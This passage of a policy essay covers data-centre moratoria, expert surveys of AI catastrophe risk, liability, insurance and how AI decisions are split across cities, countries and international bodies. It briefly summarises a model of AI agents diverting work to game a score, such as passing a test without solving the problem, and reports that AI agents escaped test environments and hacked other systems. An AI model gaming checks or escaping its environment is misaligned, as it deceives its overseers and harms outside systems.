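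Neighbours also complain about noise and water use. According to Scientific American, a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle the turbines. The property newsletter CRE Daily reported that the two Memphis sites may need up to 1.3 million gallons of cooling water a day, though the company has begun work on an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater (Urban Renewal Atlas).

Giving the decision to a government that represents everyone affected helps only if that government also measures the harm. In Iver, the decision was made by a national minister. A minister answers to the whole country, including the village, and so, unlike Mississippi's regulators, has a reason to count all of the domestic harm. But ministers approved the project without fully considering its environmental effects, as the government later conceded.

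### The pauses of 2026

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause large data centres. Her order stops state environmental permits for facilities of 50 megawatts or more. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported a pause of up to a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says the order has no fixed deadline and runs until officials finish an environmental study. The stated reasons were energy demand, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*. State legislators had passed a broader bill that set the threshold at 20 megawatts and created separate electricity and water rates for data centres (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*).

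Oakland, California, voted seven to none in October for a 45-day moratorium on data centres (Russell, *Oakland becomes latest in Bay Area to enact moratorium*, 2026). In November the council extended it by ten and a half months while planners study options, including a ban. Residents and officials had raised concerns about noise, power demand and water use, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Oakland Council Weighs Yearlong Freeze on AI Data Centers* (2026). The moratorium's sponsor, Carroll Fife, also argued that badly managed industry hurts the poorest people most (Yassin, *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/15/2026*). The dispute began over a small project, a 20,000-square-foot data centre in a former supercomputing complex downtown.

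Charlotte, North Carolina, extended its pause on data centres until October 2027. Officials are examining issues including electricity, water, noise, land use and economic benefits (Alex, 2026, *Charlotte Extends Data Center Moratorium Until 2027*). Projects approved earlier can go ahead, and one councilmember said about 5.5 million square feet of hyperscale development was already in the pipeline.

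Lochbuie, a small town in Colorado, passed a five-year pause on data centres, mainly to protect its water. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, its mayor, Jamie Jeffrey (2026), wrote that one large data centre can use as much water as the whole town. A developer then proposed a data centre in neighbouring Brighton. Lochbuie's residents would have had the noise and traffic, but no say in the decision and, presumably, none of the property tax. The developer withdrew after Brighton residents objected too.

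### When the project goes somewhere else

A pause gives officials time to write rules, but it may not reduce total harm. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) attributes about 97% of the projected growth in data-centre pollution from 2024 to 2030 to greater power use and the other 3% to changes in location.

Moving a project can increase or reduce local harm. Planned data centres are going to places with about a fifth the population density of places without one, so fewer people would breathe the exhaust. But in the Southaven fleet, turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) emit more than ten times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as turbines with it. If a pause pushes a project from a place that requires SCR to a place that doesn't, with a fifth as many people nearby, the local harm could still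 double.

It is less clear whether the new places are poorer. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that data centres don't systematically go to places with lower incomes or more non-white residents. However, Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* quotes Glen Morgenstern, an economics intern, as saying that the next wave of host communities tends to have lower incomes and fewer attorneys than the last. Both could be true, since the new places could be poorer than the suburbs of northern Virginia but still typical of the country.

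### Should a place be able to refuse?

The case for a local vote to refuse is that residents never agreed to bear these burdens and may have no other protection. *Oakland versus AI Goliath* (Lansing, 2026) notes that people in west Oakland already live about seven years less than the county average. They have also long breathed pollution from the port. One resident asked the council why the developer couldn't build "in your area, instead of my area". Larger gains for the country as a whole don't explain why west Oakland should bear the burdens, particularly if nobody plans to share the gains with it.

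But if every town refuses data centres, nobody gets the benefits. The American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* notes that online shops and remote workers also depend on data centres, and a town with a shrinking workforce may welcome a taxpayer that needs few staff. In Muller's preliminary comparison, the damage from AI's energy use is small relative to AI's potential productivity gains. The surveys of American AI users put their consumer surplus at $183 billion a year, about seven times Muller's estimate of the damage from all data centres. That is a good reason both to build data centres and to pay their neighbours, since the gains are large enough to cover the payments.

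*“Local control” of data centers is a Big Tech con* (Liu, 2026) argues that underfunded local governments are no match for developers. They may not even know which company they are dealing with. *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) passes on an Ohio county's warning signs of a disguised application, such as shell companies and vague descriptions like "technology park". Even a large city like Memphis may have settled for too little. The Daily Memphian's *Here’s what xAI will pay in property taxes* reported that xAI's bill was far below what its stated investment implied, although the company had no formal tax break.

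This is a reason to give towns help, or to set minimum terms that every developer must meet. It is a weaker reason to take away towns' right to refuse a data centre, which gives them most of their bargaining power.

### Community benefit agreements

In a *community benefit agreement*, a developer promises specific things to local people, such as jobs, money for schools or limits on noise, usually in return for their support. Suppose hosting a data centre would cost a town $10 million, and the developer would lose $40 million by using its next-best site. Any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off. A town that doesn't know about the $40 million might accept $11 million. If the next town would be an equally good site, the developer can make the two towns compete and pay even less.

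Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* argues that communities have treated data centres like warehouses and asked for little beyond construction jobs and tax revenue. Brookings' evidence on why companies choose sites suggests that a town with plenty of power and fibre can ask for much more than it thinks. A pause can also improve the town's bargaining position, because delay is expensive for a company that wants to start training a model.

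Memphis has a simpler arrangement that doesn't rely on negotiation. A city ordinance reserves 25% of the company's city property tax, up to $100 million, for direct local investment, according to NCRC. This gets money to people near the site but doesn't clean the air, and a legally binding requirement to install SCR would do more for their health. Agreements with the host also leave out people outside its boundary, and 82% of the estimated deaths from the Southaven turbines occur outside Mississippi.

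### Making data centres pay for the grid

Regulators can use special electricity tariffs to protect other customers from paying for grid capacity built for data centres. Suppose a utility builds new capacity costing $100 million a year for a data centre that then uses only 40% of the power it requested. If the company pays only for what it uses, it covers $40 million and other customers pay the remaining $60 million. A *minimum bill*, charging the company for at least 85% of the power it requested, would cut their share to $15 million. Watten and colleagues report that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts for large new customers.

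These tariffs are worth having, but they wouldn't prevent most of the increase in household costs in the Texas model. Only 32% of it came from transmission charges, about 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The other 1.1 cents came from wholesale prices, which rise for everyone when demand outgrows supply. A badly designed tariff could also make the increase larger. When Zhou and colleagues took data centres out of the group of customers that shares transmission costs, the increase for households grew from 1.64 cents to 1.87.

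Allowing new gas plants near the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents, a bigger saving than removing the whole transmission charge. But without SCR, those plants would make the air dirtier, as in Southaven. Qiang and colleagues want emission standards to apply to a turbine wherever it is used, so that a company couldn't avoid them by moving it across a state line or calling it temporary.

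## Who bears risks created in another country, and who should pay?

The American government could set one emission standard for turbines in every state, but no government has comparable authority over AI companies worldwide. The United States and China have slightly more than a fifth of the world's people and almost all of the leading AI developers. If an AI catastrophe killed people everywhere in proportion to population, nearly four in five victims would live outside those two countries.

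### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about how much harm AI could do over the next five years. It used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Experts can then correct misunderstandings or change their minds without deferring to the most famous participants. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

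The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparably large damage to things like democracy and privacy.

They did this for two futures. In one, companies and governments carry on as they are, and in the other they also take practical, cost-effective measures against the risks. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

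| Risk | Carrying on as now | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI races between companies or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, the average was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it stayed above 10% for five: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the first three in the table. None fell below 5%.

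The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users and the wider public typically scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability. The public typically scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5.

A gap like this is normal, since airline passengers don't inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation has binding standards and liability rules that make the responsible people care about the exposed ones, while AI has few of either. The study groups people by role and not by country, so it doesn't show how much of the harm would cross borders. (Nor do national statistics, which still lack good indicators of spillovers.)

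Treating $100 billion in losses like a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per life, while the American figure is $14.2 million. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but would count as catastrophic on this scale because it did about $125 billion of damage. A 12% chance of catastrophic environmental harm therefore isn't a 12% chance of a million deaths, and the study doesn't show how much of the 12% involves any deaths.

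Averages can also hide disagreement. If a fifth of the experts thought a catastrophe had a 50% chance and the rest said 2%, the average would be 11.6%. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about the most extreme outcomes. They also warn against combining the risks. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely, but these risks overlap, and a single AI-assisted attack could count under several.

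The sample may also lean towards worry, because some experts volunteered and all rated their own specialities. Nearly four-fifths came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though mostly for far deadlier events, such as 800 million deaths. Because nobody defined "practical measures", each expert imagined a different set. The study is decent evidence about which risks specialists think deserve attention first, but a government can't use it to determine whether it is within a risk limit.

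### Why each country does too little

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 billion and cuts by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people worldwide. It saves 10,000 lives in expectation, worth $100 billion at $10 million each, so the world should buy it. A country with 4% of the victims, about the American share of world population, counts only 400 of those lives. They are worth $4 billion, so the country declines. (The figures are invented.)

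If 25 countries of that size split the cost, each would pay $2 billion for a $4 billion benefit. But any one of them would do better by letting the others pay, because the safeguard protects everyone. Twelve countries could drop out and leave the other 13 paying $3.85 billion each, which is still just worth it. If a thirteenth dropped out, the remaining 12 would each have to pay $4.17 billion, more than the benefit, and the deal would collapse. Every country therefore has a reason to hold out in the hope of being one of the 12 that don't pay.

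*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) calls this *free-riding*, a familiar problem in climate policy and disease control. It also discusses an exception, in which one state has enough money and enough at stake to act whatever the others do. In the example, the country would pay at most $4 billion by itself for a safeguard that costs $50 billion. If the catastrophe would kill 1 billion people instead of 10 million, the country's own share of the benefit would be $400 billion, and it would buy the safeguard alone. That is how Shulman and Thornley could justify their prevention package by counting only American lives. Free-riding does the most damage when protection is expensive and the disaster would be terrible but would not come close to causing extinction.

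The country would buy the original safeguard alone only if it gave a foreign life at least about 48% of the weight it gives a citizen's, so a little concern for foreigners would not be enough.

Safety measures can also cause a country to lose its lead in AI. Suppose the safeguard slows the country's AI companies and $20 billion of their business goes to a foreign rival. The world as a whole loses nothing from that transfer, but the country counts it as a cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), governments face this trade-off particularly when they think other countries aren't taking similar measures. If all countries adopted the safeguard together, most of that business would stay where it was, so an agreement can lower the cost of safety as well as divide it among countries.

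The agreement is hard to trust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a country could sign and then carry on in secret, through classified programmes or private companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still concludes that coalitions are often better placed to deal with AI risks than individual companies or countries.

### Why companies may build too much

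Companies leave out other people's losses in much the same way. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, published on 25 November, modelled an economy in which companies hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents care partly about their company's profit and partly about a score that the company doesn't value, such as passing a test without solving the problem. They therefore divert some capacity from useful work. The more they divert in total, the likelier a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output:

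probability of disaster = 1 − e^(−ξX)

X is the total capacity diverted and ξ (xi) is how dangerous diversion is. Each company is too small to change X noticeably, so it treats the probability as fixed when it decides how much AI to install. But if all companies install more, both X and the probability rise.

In Pinter's main example, companies install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people's welfare. The last bit of capacity costs 0.200 but benefits society by only 0.141. Part of the gap is the extra risk. This risk also lowers the profit that companies can expect to keep, which makes useful work less attractive to the agents, so they divert even more. As companies add AI, they also compete for the workers who use it, which raises wages and makes useful work even less profitable.

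However, adding a second industry can reverse the result. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which encourages agents in that industry to do useful work, and total diversion can fall. In that case, device makers would install too little AI without intervention, and a tax on their capacity would make people worse off.

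This shows that overinvestment is possible, but not how much is happening, because Pinter chose the numbers for illustration. When he asked leading AI models for realistic numbers, their central estimates implied that the shared risk adds little to diversion for now. His model also has only one country. With several, a government that taxed AI companies only for the danger to its own citizens would leave them free to ignore the danger to everyone else.

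### Six ways to make somebody pay

If exposed countries can't prevent a risk, they might at least get paid for it. The main options differ in who pays and when.

| Remedy | Who pays | What triggers payment | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The country where the harm began | Proof that it didn't take reasonable care | Careful states owe nothing, and powerful ones can avoid court |
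| Developer liability | The AI company | A court judgment or settlement | The harm exceeds the company's assets, or nobody can trace it |
| Insurance | Insurers, out of companies' premiums | A claim that the policy covers | Exclusions and payout limits |
| Nuclear-style pool | The operator, then its industry or governments | An accident, whoever was at fault | Low ceilings, and countries that stay outside |
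| Fund like the one for climate loss and damage | Countries that choose to give | Damage in an eligible country | Too little money, and no reward for safety |
| Sharing benefits in advance | AI companies or their home countries | An agreement, or a set level of profit | Providers can withdraw access, and the risk remains |

### Suing states and companies

The Institut de Droit International (2023) quotes the International Court of Justice as confirming that states must ensure that activities under their control "respect the environment of other States". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a similar duty covers any threat to life from a state's territory, including AI development. Costa Rica holds that the duty extends to non-physical harm through digital systems, such as disinformation campaigns that injure individuals.

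But this is a duty of *due diligence*, which means taking reasonable care. If a government supervised a laboratory properly and an accident still killed people abroad, the government would not have broken the rule. The United Nations' International Law Commission began working on such cases in 1978 and finished a set of principles for allocating the losses in 2006. They recommend making the operator pay even without proof of fault, but they aren't binding.

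Getting a state into court is also hard. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. No country brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over the 1986 Chernobyl accident, although fallout kept some Welsh sheep farms under restrictions until 2012.

Victims could sue the company instead. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything. Under *strict liability*, patients wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they would still have to show which system caused the harm.

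Even a perfect court couldn't collect enough after a catastrophe. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion had to pay $10 million for every death it caused, and could buy the $50 billion safeguard itself. The catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, but the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, which makes it what lawyers call *judgment-proof*. The safeguard would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, saving the company only $1 billion in expected damages, a fiftieth of what the safeguard costs.

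One answer, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is to make leading AI companies share any liability that one of them can't pay. With five companies of that size, the safeguard would save them a combined $5 billion, which is still far too little. But each company would have good reason to watch the others and to object if one started cutting corners in a race.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. Courts could apply these damages to near misses. If an AI system caused a small accident that had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a $100 trillion catastrophe, the court could add $100 million to the damages. The company would then pay while it still has the money. The weakness is that a judge would have to choose between rival experts' estimates of the probability.

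### Insurance and nuclear-style pools

Insurance can improve safety before anything goes wrong, because insurers inspect their customers and charge riskier ones more. It works best for harms that are fairly common and limited in size. But Trout (2026) reported in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Allen (2026) proposed government measures to bring insurers back in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

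Catastrophes are far harder to insure. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Payout limits also weaken the incentive to be safe, because the insurer doesn't pay for damage above the limit. If a policy pays at most $10 billion, a safeguard that lowers the chance of a full payout by 0.1 percentage points reduces the insurer's expected payout by only $10 million.

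Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes on which to base prices. Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) suggests that the American government make them price hypothetical ones, as it already does for terrorist attacks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in more capital, though the whole existing catastrophe bond market is worth only tens of billions of dollars.

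Nuclear power offers a more complete model. American reactor operators must buy as much private insurance as they can, and after a major accident at any reactor, all of them owe an extra premium. Reddy notes that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety and helped prompt the industry to set up its own inspection body. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar structure for AI, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses and government cover for the largest ones.

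*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues that leading AI companies should jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards, investigate incidents and pay for shared safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in such schemes, but there is a real precedent in the nuclear industry.

Nuclear treaties also deal with harm across borders. Under the Paris Convention, victims can claim from the reactor's operator without proving fault, in the courts of the country where the accident happened. According to Tran, the minimum cover is €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member countries together. At $10 million per death, the €1.5 billion total would compensate for fewer than 200 deaths. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that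 the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion (about $190 billion at the time), more than 100 times that total.

An international treaty on liability for AI would face arguments that countries have already had over nuclear liability. Careful countries asked why they should pay for mismanagement elsewhere, and China, which has a large nuclear industry, stayed outside both main treaties. It is also harder to tell who operates an AI system than who operates a reactor. A treaty that made the local user pay could bankrupt a start-up in Nairobi over a flaw in an American model, while one that made the developer pay for everything might lead the developer to stop offering the model in Kenya.

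### Funds and shared benefits

A fund can pay victims without finding out who harmed them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international programme compensated people in poorer countries who had serious reactions to vaccines, without requiring them to prove fault. Tran notes that it covered even conflict zones. A similar fund could help a clinic in Malawi after an AI-assisted cyberattack, even if nobody identified the attacker or the model.

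Taxpayers had a good reason to cover vaccine injuries because vaccines protect the public. But AI companies mostly work for profit, and Tran warns that public compensation could leave them with the gains while taxpayers bear the losses.

The UN fund for climate loss and damage relies on voluntary payments. Countries agreed to create it in 2022 on the understanding that it did not involve liability or compensation, which is probably why rich countries accepted it. Their pledges in the first three years came to less than $1 billion, while estimates of the damage in developing countries run to hundreds of billions a year. A compulsory levy of 1% on the $750 billion that the five largest American builders of AI data centres expect to spend in 2026 would raise $7.5 billion. But the levy would improve safety only if its rate depended on risk, because careful and reckless companies would otherwise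 pay the same rate.

Countries could also share AI's benefits before any harm occurs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) describes a public-private partnership that would give underserved societies access to advanced AI. There is a fair case for this, because a global catastrophe would harm everyone, whereas 96% of the value of the working time that AI saves is currently in high-income countries. Sharing benefits early also helps people who would otherwise wait years for a court, or who would not survive to go to one.

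However, access is an unreliable form of compensation because it can be withdrawn. The American order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from two models within hours. Blomquist and colleagues note that sharing safety advances can also spread dangerous capabilities. Shares in AI companies would be harder to take back than access, but people with no savings can't buy them. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that selling shares to the public would legitimise enormous returns for founders and early investors.

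The payment can be small if the risk is small. In the safeguard example, omitting the safeguard gives each of the world's 8 billion people an extra 1.25-in-a-million risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, compensation for that risk would be $12.50 each. But someone with a twentieth of the income, who valued safety in proportion, might accept 63 cents. A company that paid people only what they would accept could therefore buy the agreement of the poorest for almost nothing. Paying everyone the same amount would avoid this.

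### Can payment replace consent?

Suppose a driver races through a village every weekend and pays for every injury out of the prize money. Most people would still want the driver to stop. The money doesn't restore the villagers' say in whether to run the risk.

However, requiring everyone's consent is impossible. If each of 8 billion people had a veto, one person could stop aircraft from flying over houses or block an AI system that cured a common cancer. People put up with many risks they never agreed to, partly because they impose similar risks on others and share in the benefits. For example, lorries endanger pedestrians but also deliver the food they eat. For such small risks, a fair share of the benefits and reliable compensation seem to be enough to justify going ahead without consent.

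This defence is weaker for frontier AI. A farmer in Chad imposes no comparable risk on people in California and gets little of the benefit. Exposed countries also have nothing to bargain with. A town can negotiate a community benefit agreement because it can refuse permission for a data centre, but Chad has no such power over a laboratory in San Francisco.

The size of a risk also affects whether anyone could pay for it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, although he considers the risk from current models low. These are personal estimates. But if the risk were 10%, compensating everyone on Earth at $10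 million a life would cost $1 million per person, or more than 60 years of the world's total output. Even that might not be enough, because someone who would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death might refuse any sum for a one-in-ten chance.

Governments could consent on their citizens' behalf. The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would cover sharing benefits, reducing risks and establishing a legitimate process for key decisions about humanity's future. Getting consent from governments is more practical than asking everyone, but an unelected government could sell its people's consent and keep the money. If every government had to agree, any one of them could hold out for an enormous payment.

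A risk limit is one way to combine payment and consent. Developers could go ahead with activities below the limit if they paid for the risk and shared the benefits. Above it, payment would not be enough without the agreement of the people exposed, or of governments that really represent them.

### What is left if nobody survives

Compensation for a death goes to the victim's relatives. After human extinction, there would be no relatives to receive it, no court to award it and no company to pay it. Ordinary insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, and nobody would be left to claim, so a company's premium would stay the same even if it doubled its chance of causing extinction.

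Only payments made before harm occurs can still affect what a company does. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that governments charge AI developers a compulsory fee based on the risk they create. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own, and would reward the experts using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. This method asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, then favours answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. It is meant to reward honest answers even when nobody can check them.

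If the company in the safeguard example had to pay a fee equal to the expected harm, buying the $50 billion safeguard would cut that fee by $100 billion, so the company would buy it. Under liability, the safeguard saved the company only $1 billion. But if the government counted only its own citizens' deaths, the fee would fall by just $4 billion and the company would not buy the safeguard. The fee would also go to the developer's home government, so people abroad would receive none of it unless the law gave them a share.

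The fee becomes enormous when the risk is extinction. At $10 million per life, the lives of everyone now on Earth are worth $80,000 trillion, so a company worth $1 trillion would owe its entire value for a one-in-80,000 chance of killing them all. The fee would in practice ban anything riskier, unless the government also paid the company for public benefits, such as lives saved by new medicines. A government that accepted those figures could simply set a risk limit of one in 80,000.

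## Which decisions belong to cities, countries and international bodies?

Each level of government can handle only some AI decisions. A national government could set a risk limit of one in 80,000 for its own AI companies, but a laboratory in another country could ignore it. A city council has even less influence over that laboratory, but it can immediately stop its own housing office from using a faulty chatbot.

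### A test for matching decisions to levels

A decision belongs at the lowest level of government that can

- observe the effect,
- control its cause, and
- answer to the people affected.

The EU's treaties contain a similar principle called *subsidiarity*. Decisions should start at the lowest level because local officials know their area and residents can vote them out more easily. Places that choose differently can also learn from each other. A decision should move up only when the lower level fails one of the conditions. For example, Mississippi's regulators could control the gas turbines in Southaven, but they answer only to Mississippi, where fewer than a fifth of the estimated deaths occur.

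| Decision | Who can observe the effect? | Who can control the cause? | Who answers to those affected? | Level that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in schools, permits or housing | City staff and residents | The city | The city | City |
| Terms for buying AI | The city for local errors, a national laboratory for hidden faults | The buyer, if it is a big enough customer | The city | City, using national tests |
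| Help for people who lose jobs | National statisticians | The national government, through taxes, benefits and employment law | The national government | Country |
| Safety of frontier models | A few specialist institutes | The developer's home country and large markets | No single government | Country for inspection, international body for the limit |
| Harm that crosses borders | The countries harmed | The country where it starts | No single government | International body |

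Decisions about jobs belong mainly to countries, because a mayor can see a call centre close but would need data from many towns to tell whether AI was the cause. Cities can still run training courses, since they know which employers are hiring.

Cities and national governments can share procurement decisions more evenly. Suppose 500 cities want to use an AI tool for checking benefit claims, and a thorough test costs $200,000. Testing it separately would cost them $100 million. If a national laboratory ran the test once and each city added a $20,000 trial on its own cases, the total would be $10.2 million. The local trials are still necessary because a tool can pass in a laboratory and fail in a clinic with different lighting.

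No single level passes the test for frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-equipped government testers, but it described its own conclusions as highly uncertain in a letter to the prime minister, quoted in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The United States and China control most of the developers, and neither government is accountable to the rest of the world. The practical solution is to divide the job, with countries setting the limit together, the developer's home country inspecting, and everyone preparing for failure.

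One objection is that international bodies don't answer to voters either. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. An international limit gets its legitimacy from the governments that agree to it, so it is only as democratic as they are. This is a reason to give international bodies only the decisions that countries can't handle alone.

### What cities do now

Cities have the most control over AI when they buy it. A contract can require the supplier to show that a tool works for local residents and to report errors, and it can let the city stop paying if the tool fails. Amsterdam wrote standard contract terms for algorithms in 2018, and the EU based its model clauses for public buyers on them.

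One city rarely has much bargaining power. Suppose a supplier would have to spend $5 million to make its tool's decisions easier to appeal, and each city's contract brings in $1 million of profit. The supplier would rather lose one city's contract than make the change, but it would make the change if ten cities insisted on it, because it would otherwise lose $10 million of profit.

A natural place to organise joint purchasing would be the Mayors AI Forum, which Bloomberg Philanthropies and Johns Hopkins University launched in Madrid in April 2026. Its ten founding cities, including Tokyo, London, Nairobi and Bogotá, have more than 100 million residents between them (SmartCitiesWorld, 2026). The mayors plan to work with companies as they design tools, to spread proven uses, and to influence national and global policy. The aims that the forum's backers announced don't include joint purchasing.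 One member of Bloomberg Philanthropies' board is also president of Google, which sells AI to governments, so the mayors might do better to negotiate contracts elsewhere.

Global Cities Hub, a Geneva organisation that connects cities with international bodies, called local and regional governments "the missing governance layer" in a July speech to the UN's dialogue on AI. It argued that the UN's scientific panel had identified what needs governing but not who governs in practice. Many safeguards for people's rights depend on schools, social services, housing offices, local police and public purchasing. The organisation asked the UN to recognise local governments as a distinct group and include them in its consultations.

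The claim is right about how people experience AI, and there is some indirect evidence for it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents often dealt with security and reliability but rarely with environmental harm or the devaluation of human effort, and most that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. Data-centre noise and the loss of an office job are the sort of problems people take to a local councillor. But the study measures only what federal officials wrote about. It counted proposals as well as laws in force, and it left out general laws, such as those on pollution, so people may have protections that it missed.

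Cities have a much weaker claim to decisions about frontier models. A seat in UN consultations would let them report harms that national officials overlook, but it would not give them the authority to inspect AI laboratories.

### What the EU can enforce

The EU's AI Act divides supervision roughly in line with the test. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which are the same product in every member state. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported the change that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

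The power to restrict access is probably stronger than the power to fine. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion. If a safeguard cost €2 billion, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. But if it made a quarter of its sales in the EU, losing that market would cost it €10 billion a year in sales.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission cannot act against a model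 until it is on sale in Europe, even though the model might first do serious damage while its developer is testing it.

### The American dispute over state laws

California and New York have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, but the federal government is trying to override, or *preempt*, state AI laws. An executive order that Donald Trump signed in December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

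None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws. But pressure can still lead a state to change its law. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it in May before any judge had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

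Congress could decide whether federal law overrides state AI laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

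The two members' FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, protections for children, purchasing rules, and rules for people and companies that use AI. In November, Trahan proposed *floor preemption*, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would also survive. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

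Both sides have a case under the allocation test. A frontier model is the same product in California and Texas, so if California's rules shape it, Texans live with rules they had no vote on. That is a good argument for a national standard for developers, but not for overriding state laws before one exists, because then nobody would be regulating developers. Applying the test would lead to roughly the same distinction between developers and users as the FRONTIER Act makes.

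### What international bodies do now

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, gave every member state a chance to speak, including those with no AI industry. This makes it the closest there is to a body that answers to everyone affected. But its output was a non-binding summary by the co-chairs, and it can't inspect a company or stop a project. It is due to meet again in New York in 2027.

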